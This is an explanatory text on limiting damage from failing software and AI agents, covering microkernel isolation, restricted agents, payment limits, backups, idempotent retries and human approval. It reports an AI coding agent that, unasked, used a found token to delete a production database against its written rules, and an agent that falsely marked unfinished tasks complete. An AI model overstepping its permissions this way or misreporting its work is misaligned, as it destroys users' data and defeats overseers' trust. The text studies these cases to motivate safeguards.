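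The argument applies only if the essential function is small enough to separate from the rest. Burns and Littlewood observe in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* that even in safety-critical software, much of the code does other work, such as collecting performance data. The simple channel can leave out this code.

### Evidence from Linux

An operating system's kernel has full control of the computer, so an attacker who exploits a flaw anywhere in it may be able to take over everything. The Linux kernel has about 26 million lines of code, while the seL4 microkernel has about 9,000, few enough to prove correct at two or three times the usual cost per line. In a system built on seL4, device drivers, file storage and networking run as separate programs with limited rights.

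Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, examined all 115 Linux flaws that had a critical security rating by late 2017. For each, they asked what an attacker could do to a carefully written application if the same flaw existed in a hypothetical system that was built on seL4 and had all of Linux's functions. Two of the researchers classified each flaw separately, and the third settled disagreements. They had enough information to classify 112 of the flaws.

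| Effect on the application | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No harm, with any microkernel | 33 | 29% |
| No harm, but only if the microkernel is verified | 12 | 11% |
| The attacker can stop a service but not read or change data | 19 | 17% |
| The attacker can read or change some data | 43 | 38% |
| As serious as before | 5 | 4% |

One flaw, in a driver for wireless USB devices, let an attacker crash the Linux kernel, and perhaps take control of it, with a specially made data packet. On a microkernel, the attacker would gain only the driver's own rights, which allow little more than exchanging messages with the Wi-Fi program. By contrast, a flaw in a phone's touchscreen driver let attackers rewrite the software that starts the phone. That software runs before the kernel, so even a kernel proven correct could not help.

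Only 12 of the 107 improvements come from the proof. The rest come from separating the parts and limiting their rights, which is encouraging for designers who cannot afford a proof.

Biggs and colleagues conclude that 96% of the flaws would no longer be critical. The more useful figure is 57%, because the 96% includes the 43 flaws that still let an attacker read or change data. Even 57% is a best case, because it assumes that the application trusts other services as little as possible, for example by encrypting its files, and most existing applications do not. The study also leaves out new flaws that might appear when designers split an operating system into many communicating programs. The researchers have a stake in the result, too. Heiser, one of the researchers, describes spending about 25 years improving microkernels, including seL4, in the blog post *Microkernels Really Do Improve Security*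 (2018). However, the researchers published their rating for every flaw, so anyone can check their judgements.

### Agents with little room to act

Companies that use AI agents have adopted a similar approach. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the developers of 86 agents in regular or trial use between April and November 2025. Of the 60 who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said ten or fewer, and 47% said fewer than five. Frequent intervention lets people correct mistakes before they accumulate over a long task.

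Sixteen of the 20 teams used fixed workflows, in which people define the sequence of steps in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers, always looks up the patient's coverage first, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and finally identifies risks. The model has some freedom within each step but cannot skip or add steps.

Other teams limited what their agents could do. One agent investigates faults in live systems and writes reports, but only engineers can act on them. Some agents can make changes only in an isolated copy of the system, which must pass rule-based checks before anything reaches the real one. Another agent has the same access as the person using it, so it cannot open files that person cannot.

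Pan and colleagues did not compare the failure rates of restricted and unrestricted agents, so these results describe what teams do but don't show how well it works. The researchers recruited participants partly through their own professional networks, and with 60 answers, the 68% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points even if the sample is representative. The survey also predates the current models, which can work alone for much longer, so companies may since have allowed more steps. But the teams gave reasons for their limits, such as unpredictable plans and the difficulty of checking results, that better models only partly address.

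### Hard limits on payments

The refund shop could put a small program between the agent and the payment service. It would reject a refund unless:

- the customer has paid for the order
- total refunds on the order would not exceed the price paid
- the money goes back to the card that paid
- the refund is no more than $100
- total refunds for the day would not exceed $2,000

The shop needs the daily limit because an agent stuck in a loop could send 50 refunds of $100, each within the limit for a single refund. The daily limit caps refunds at $2,000 a day, whatever the agent does. This guarantee doesn't depend on the model, the prompt or the mix of orders, so the shop can rely on it without estimating the agent's failure rate.

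Even a program this small can have faults. It has to read the price and earlier refunds from the payment records, because an agent that misread an order would supply the wrong price. It also has to check the daily total and reserve the money in a single operation. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together when the total is $1,900 could both pass the check and push it over the limit to $2,100. But with only five rules, engineers can find such faults by review, by testing amounts just above and below each limit, or by proof.

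### Where the approach stops working

Some tasks have no simple, safe fallback. A shop can hold a refund overnight, and a warehouse robot can usually stop. But a drone inspecting a mine cannot switch off in mid-air, so the engineers in one of Farrell and colleagues' case studies had to make sure it could retrace its path and land if it lost its signal. This is much harder to verify than braking. A program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis has no safe default, because treating nobody can kill and treating everybody is expensive. A fallback can also be safe for one machine but not for a fleet, as when Waymo's cars waited for remote confirmation during the San Francisco power cut and added to the congestion.

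Many harms are also hard to express as a rule. The agent could wrongly refuse a $40 refund and send the customer an insulting letter without breaking any of the five payment rules. Pan and colleagues found that 74% of teams relied on people to check their agents' results, while 42% used rule-based checks. They suggest that work such as customer support requires judgement that simple checks cannot capture. About half the teams also used a language model as a judge. The model can assess a letter's tone, but nobody can examine the model completely, and it may make the same errors as the agent. Every interviewed team that used one also had people review some of the results.

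Restrictions also reduce what an agent can do. If 85% of the shop's refunds are under $100, a clerk still has to handle 150 of every 1,000. Raising the limit would save the clerk time but allow more expensive mistakes. An agent in a fixed workflow cannot handle problems that nobody planned for, although handling such problems is one of the main reasons to use an agent instead of an ordinary program.

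Even so, narrow agents can be worth having. Among developers in the survey who had compared their agent with other software or with human workers, 83% preferred the agent. That figure is probably too high, because teams that preferred the alternative would be less likely to be using an agent. Only one of the 20 interviewed teams let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment where automated tests checked every change. Like Sha's sorting program, that agent could use any method because the system checked the result before using it.

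## Limiting damage and recovering from failure

Testing, proof and voting are meant to make failures rarer, but engineers can also limit how much damage each failure does and how long it lasts, which is often cheaper. For example, a $100 limit on a refund agent keeps its mistakes small, although the agent can still send $40 to the wrong customer.

### Rarer failures and shorter ones

If a system runs for an average time m between failures and repairs take an average time r, its availability is m/(m + r). With one failure per 1,000 hours, a ten-hour repair gives an availability of about 99%, and a six-minute repair gives 99.99%. To reach 99.99% with ten-hour repairs, the system could fail only about once in 100,000 hours.

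The faster repair is also much easier to demonstrate. By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours without a failure, or about 34 years for one copy. A team can break a test system 20 times in an afternoon and time the repairs, although a planned exercise is easier than a real emergency.

Repair time starts at the moment of failure, so it includes the time before anyone notices. If noticing takes an hour, the six-minute repair becomes a 66-minute outage, and availability falls to about 99.9%.

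This arithmetic applies only to harm that ends when service returns. Restarting the refund agent in six minutes does not undo the harm from a letter that gave one customer's address to another, and no repair helps the passengers of a crashed aircraft. When harm is permanent, the operator has to prevent the failure or limit its reach in advance, for example by letting the agent see only one customer's records at a time.

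### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the one its customers were using. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and a company called Railway hosted the database. Secondary accounts conflict on whose access key the agent used. The statements from the two companies, Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* and Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agree that it belonged to the customer. Crane is PocketOS's founder, and Abdelwahab wrote for Railway. Together they give this sequence:

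1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes, when it found that some login details did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.
2. It looked for an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage PocketOS's web domains.
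3. The token also allowed deletions. The agent used it to send one request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands.
4. Railway deleted the volume immediately. It held the production data.
5. The volume's backups disappeared with it, and the newest other copy PocketOS could find was three months old.

Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes but still did not know more than 30 hours later whether the data could be saved. Railway had disaster backups at another site. According to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive and Crane getting in touch. The outage lasted more than a day, although the repair took half an hour. Meanwhile, customers were arriving to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane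 helped the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane wrote the statement before the recovery, and some later accounts repeat its bleakest part. For example, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes the backups as unrecoverable.

A different measure could have stopped or reversed the loss at each step.

| What went wrong | What would have helped | What existed at the time |
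|---|---|---|
| The agent found a token | Keeping production tokens out of its reach | A token in a file it could read |
| The token allowed deletions | Narrower permissions | A token for the whole account, the broadest kind |
| One request was enough | Confirmation by a person | No confirmation for requests through the API |
| The deletion took effect at once | Delayed deletion | A 48-hour delay on Railway's dashboard, but none through the API |
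| The backups went too | Separate backups | Off-site copies that PocketOS needed Railway's help to use |

The two companies disagree about permissions. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full power. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but conceded that Railway did not make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging would have prevented the loss. But Crane wanted to limit which operations a token can perform, and Railway's limits don't do that. A token for managing production domains might still have been able to delete production data.

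A confirmation step would have helped only if the agent could not complete it itself. An agent can type "DELETE" as easily as a person can, so Crane suggests requiring approval through a separate channel, such as a text message.

Delayed deletion would have worked regardless of who sent the request or why. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through its API and to the deletion of backups. The lack of a delay had already harmed another customer. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, and an employee explains that the recovery window applies only to deletions made through the dashboard.

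PocketOS had also given the agent written rules against destructive actions. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This answer is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it afterwards, when asked. It does show that the rules were in the text available to the model and did not prevent the deletion.

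### Permissions and separate environments

Under the principle of least privilege, each part of a system has only the access its current task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. Jarmak recommends giving agents read-only access by default. An agent investigating a failed software release could read the logs and propose restoring the previous version. A person would then approve a token that allows only that change and expires after use.

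An agent that cannot delete a backup directly may still be able to change the policy that protects it, find an administrator's password, or ask another program with wider rights to delete it. A list of the agent's tools does not reveal these indirect routes. Engineers therefore have to try the forbidden action with the agent's own access and confirm that the system refuses it. They also have to check that the permitted action works, because a repair tool gives no protection if nobody can use it.

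Read-only access doesn't prevent leaks, since an agent can disclose anything it can read. Too little access causes different mistakes. Jarmak cites one company's account of a year of using internal agents, in which agents with very narrow permissions made decisions from incomplete information.

A test environment limits damage only if it is actually separate from real systems. PocketOS's agent was working in staging, but the token it found also worked in production. The misconfigured cybersecurity tests at Anthropic had a similar fault. Even a well-isolated environment can differ so much from the real one that a change works in testing but fails in use.

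### Undo and backups

Delayed deletion hides data first and removes it later, so it protects only against mistakes that somebody notices in time. A company would probably notice within 48 hours that its bookings were gone, but it might not notice missing old tax records until the next audit.

An undo function also covers only some operations. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another Railway customer had erased a database's contents by running a command inside it, and hoped for the same recovery as PocketOS. Someone replied that the cases were very different, because Railway's safeguards cover the deletion of a volume and this customer's volume still existed.

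Backups can reverse both kinds of mistake, but restoring one loses whatever changed after it was made. With daily backups, that is 12 hours of work on average. Point-in-time recovery reduces the loss by also saving a log of every change, which the database can replay up to the moment before the mistake. Restoring can also delete other backups. Railway warns that restoring one of its volume backups removes any newer ones.

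A copy helps with recovery only if the failure that destroys the original doesn't also destroy the copy. Replication keeps several live copies in sync, so it protects against a broken disk but also repeats a deletion on every copy. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian fund that managed $124 billion. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024), copies in other regions did not prevent the loss, and the fund recovered because it had a backup with another company. Railway also depended on Google Cloud, and it went offline in May 2026 when Google Cloud blocked its account.

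### Crashes in the middle of a task

Long tasks need protection against crashes as well as mistakes. A checkpoint is a saved record of progress from which a replacement process can continue. If crashes occur at a constant rate, averaging one every m hours, work that needs t uninterrupted hours takes m(e^(t/m) − 1) hours on average. A 20-hour job on a machine that crashes every 10 hours on average would take about 64 hours if each crash sent it back to the start. With a checkpoint every hour, it would take about 21 hours, not counting the time needed to save and restart.

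Netflix moved the coordination of its cloud operations into a service that records progress and resumes after a crash. According to a Netflix report cited by Jarmak, the share of deployments that failed for temporary reasons fell from about 4% to 0.0001%. Netflix measured this result itself. It also changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from saving progress.

Even with checkpoints, a crash between taking an action and recording it can cause the action to be repeated. Suppose the refund agent asks the payment service to send $40, the service pays, and the agent crashes before recording the payment. Its replacement finds an unfinished step and pays again. If the agent instead recorded the payment first, a crash before the request would leave the customer without the refund. Because the shop's records and the payment service are separate systems, no order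 of steps prevents both errors.

The usual remedy is to make the operation idempotent, which means that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once:

1. The agent saves its decision together with a unique key, such as "order 5831, refund 1".
2. It sends the request and the key to the payment service.
3. If the key is new, the service reserves it and pays. If not, the service returns the earlier result without paying again.
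4. The agent records the result.

After a crash, the replacement sends the same key, so it cannot cause a second payment. The key has to identify the specific refund, because a new key for every attempt would let a retry issue the refund twice, and a key that identified only the customer would block a legitimate refund next month.

Saving the decision matters more for agents than for ordinary programs, because a model asked again after a crash might choose $45 or a replacement lamp, and the shop could end up providing both. Jarmak therefore treats model calls as natural points to save.

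Some outside services do not accept such keys, so the agent has to check what happened before it tries again, or stop and ask a person. In a demonstration, Jarmak killed two versions of a program just after each had sent a code-hosting service a request to merge a change. The simple version sent the request again and reported success. The guarded version sent it only once, alerted a person and marked the job as failed. This single demonstration does not measure how often recovery fails, but it shows why a team cannot judge recovery by whether the program reports success.

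A checkpoint can also preserve a false record of what has been done. In a case that Jarmak quotes from a practitioner, an agent took over a task list on which almost every item was ticked off, although the previous attempt had changed nothing. The new agent also changed nothing, but it ticked off the remaining items and declared the work finished. A resumed agent should therefore compare the saved record with the actual files or payments before it continues.

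### Gradual release, approval and automatic stops

Companies often give a new version to a small share of users first. Suppose a shop with 100,000 orders a day sends 1% of them to a new agent that fails on one order in 1,000. The shop can expect one failure a day, instead of the 100 it would expect if the agent handled every order. But the first day has a 37% chance of passing without a failure, and the shop would need about three days to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

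A small release can also be unrepresentative. Machines differ in hardware and workload, so a change that works on one may fail on another (Li, Cai and Lou, *Pilot Execution*, 2026). A small release limits damage only if the new version cannot affect the rest of the system. For example, an agent that handles 1% of orders but can delete the shared database puts every order at risk.

Human approval can prevent irreversible actions if the approval controls what happens. Jarmak adopts four conditions from earlier research on oversight: the person must be able to stop the action, see the relevant evidence, decide freely, and intend to do the checking. For example, if an agent is about to delete a database, a request for permission to "continue" fails the second condition because it does not name the database.

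Even a well-designed approval step can fail technically. Jarmak built a queue to hold actions for human review and found that scripts could bypass it when some components were missing. A simple test is to reject a harmless action and see whether it happens anyway. Approval rates can also overstate an agent's reliability. If a reviewer accepts every database query after correcting its date range, the approval rate is 100%, but every query would have been wrong without the reviewer.

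Automatic stops act faster than people. A shop that uses a runtime monitor to check each of its agent's actions could also suspend the agent after five failed payments in a minute. The stop has to work from outside the agent, record any unfinished payment, and respond safely to its own faults. In *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks*, Erman, Francini and Papadis (2026) warn of a fallback mode that keeps a service running but quietly skips its policy checks. An automatic stop can also shut down too much. In HDFS, a system that stores files across many machines, a brief fault in the central server once caused every storage server to shut down. Programmers had meant the shutdown for servers with the wrong software version, but their code applied it to every kind of error.

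### Faults in recovery code

The HDFS shutdown example comes from *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014), a study of 198 randomly chosen failures in five widely used distributed systems. The study classed 48 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access or data. In 92% of these, the original problem was not fatal and the software had detected it, but the code for handling it was wrong. Only 25% of the other failures involved bad error handling.

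Simple tests or reviews could have caught the mistakes behind 58% of the catastrophic failures. In 25% of the failures, the code ignored the error or only logged it. In 8%, it shut down the whole cluster unnecessarily, and in 2%, the programmers had left a note to finish the code later. In one of those cases, the unfinished code led to a failure on a cluster of 4,000 machines. A test that ran the faulty lines even once would have exposed the mistakes in another 23%.

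The sample leaves out all the errors that software handled correctly, so these figures do not show that error handling usually fails. Also, nearly half of the catastrophic failures came from one database, HBase. But the difference between 92% and 25% is large, and a plausible explanation is that error-handling code, like other safeguards, rarely runs. Testing it need not require a large cluster, since three machines were enough to reproduce 98% of all the failures.

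Newer research suggests that the problem persists. Li and colleagues examined 75 serious recovery failures from eight systems, 38% of them since 2019. Automatic recovery caused 61% of the failures and manual recovery caused the rest, and 13% of the failures lost data. In one case, an HBase server crashed while reading a damaged file. The system then passed its work from server to server through the cluster, and each one crashed reading the same file, so spare servers did not help.

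Small changes to the recovery procedure, such as tolerating a minor error or waiting for another step to finish, would have prevented 63% of these failures. The problems are hard to find beforehand because 92% of the failures involved interactions between different threads, programs or services. The researchers therefore built a tool that rehearses a recovery on the live system, running the real recovery code but sending any changes to a temporary copy. The tool exposed 17 of 20 known recovery failures and lengthened recoveries that took more than ten seconds by about 18%. It is less suited to finding problems that build up over many recoveries.

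The study cannot show how often recovery fails, because the researchers searched for reports that mentioned it. Programs that automate cloud operations present a similar risk. In *Who Watches the Watchers?*, Gu, Tang and colleagues (2026) analysed 412 failures in 13 of these programs. They found that the programs largely prevent human mistakes, but that their own faults can harm the applications they manage. They also report that a simple testing tool found 86 new bugs in six popular such programs.

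### People as the backup

When automatic recovery fails, a person usually has to take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is a poor plan in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people with the rest. Operators then get little practice but have to step in when something unusual has gone wrong and the job needs the most skill.

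Operators also lack current knowledge of what the process is doing. People who controlled a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a sense of it, but someone who takes over suddenly has no time to prepare. Constant watching doesn't solve the problem, because even motivated people cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens.

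Automation can also hide a growing problem. A controller that keeps correcting for a leak holds the readings steady until the leak exceeds what it can correct, and the operator then has to handle a crisis without having seen it develop. Bainbridge concludes that automatic systems should fail obviously and report unusual corrections.

The right response to a failure depends on how quickly it develops. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If the failure develops over several minutes, a person may have time to work out what is happening. If it develops in seconds and no reliable automatic response exists, Bainbridge argues against building the system if its failure would be unacceptable. Regular practice by hand or in a simulator helps with the cases in between, so the most successful automation may need the most spending on training.

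The paper supports its argument with earlier studies and does not measure how often takeovers fail. Plant operators also differ from software engineers, many of whom work on the system every day. Even so, a later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found the same problems in newer technology, including cloud computing. That review relied on published cases and does not show how common the problems are.

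### Agents as first responders

Software companies usually have engineers take turns being on call day and night to fix problems. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (2026), Boris Tane argues that agents now write most code, but people still operate it in much the same way. Tane wants agents to investigate every alert, fix what they can, and call a person only when a problem is new, with the evidence already gathered. Tane has founded a company on this idea, but other companies are moving in the same direction. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that responds first when the company's software fails to build or deploy. Google's *AI in SRE* describes agents for complex on-call work that operate within rules the company sets in advance.

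There is a strong case for using agents on ordinary incidents. Suppose an engineer needs an hour to wake up, log in and fix a typical problem. An agent fixes 80% of problems in five minutes and hands over the rest after ten, so those take 70 minutes in total. The average falls from 60 minutes to 18. The engineer also sleeps through most nights and starts the difficult cases with the logs already sorted.

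Rare bad repairs can cancel this gain. If the agent turns one incident in 100 into a 50-hour outage, the average rises to about 47 minutes. At two in 100, it rises to about 77 minutes, which is worse than without the agent. A team with 100 incidents a year would need three years without such an outage to show with 95% confidence that the agent causes one in fewer than 1% of incidents.

Hochstein warns that agents may worsen an outage, and that risk depends on whether they call for help in time. An agent that misjudges a problem may not recognise that it needs help, and it must have permission to change the live system to be useful. It may still be making changes when engineers arrive. Hochstein also expects more capable models to be harder to predict. The warning is a forecast rather than a report of an actual outage, but it is plausible because agents in the Princeton tests were poor at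 telling their successes from their failures.

Bainbridge's problem would get worse as well. In a team of five with 100 incidents a year, each engineer now handles 20. If agents fixed 80% of them, each engineer would handle four, and those would be the hardest.

A company can limit the risk and keep much of the benefit by letting the agent investigate freely but make only changes that are easy to reverse, such as restarting a server. It can also limit the agent to one or two attempts and alert an engineer as soon as the first begins. The engineer also needs a switch that removes the agent's access at once, so that it can't interfere with repairs. Jarmak advises widening an agent's authority separately for each type of action, because hundreds of successful restarts are no evidence that it can safely replace passwords or delete data.
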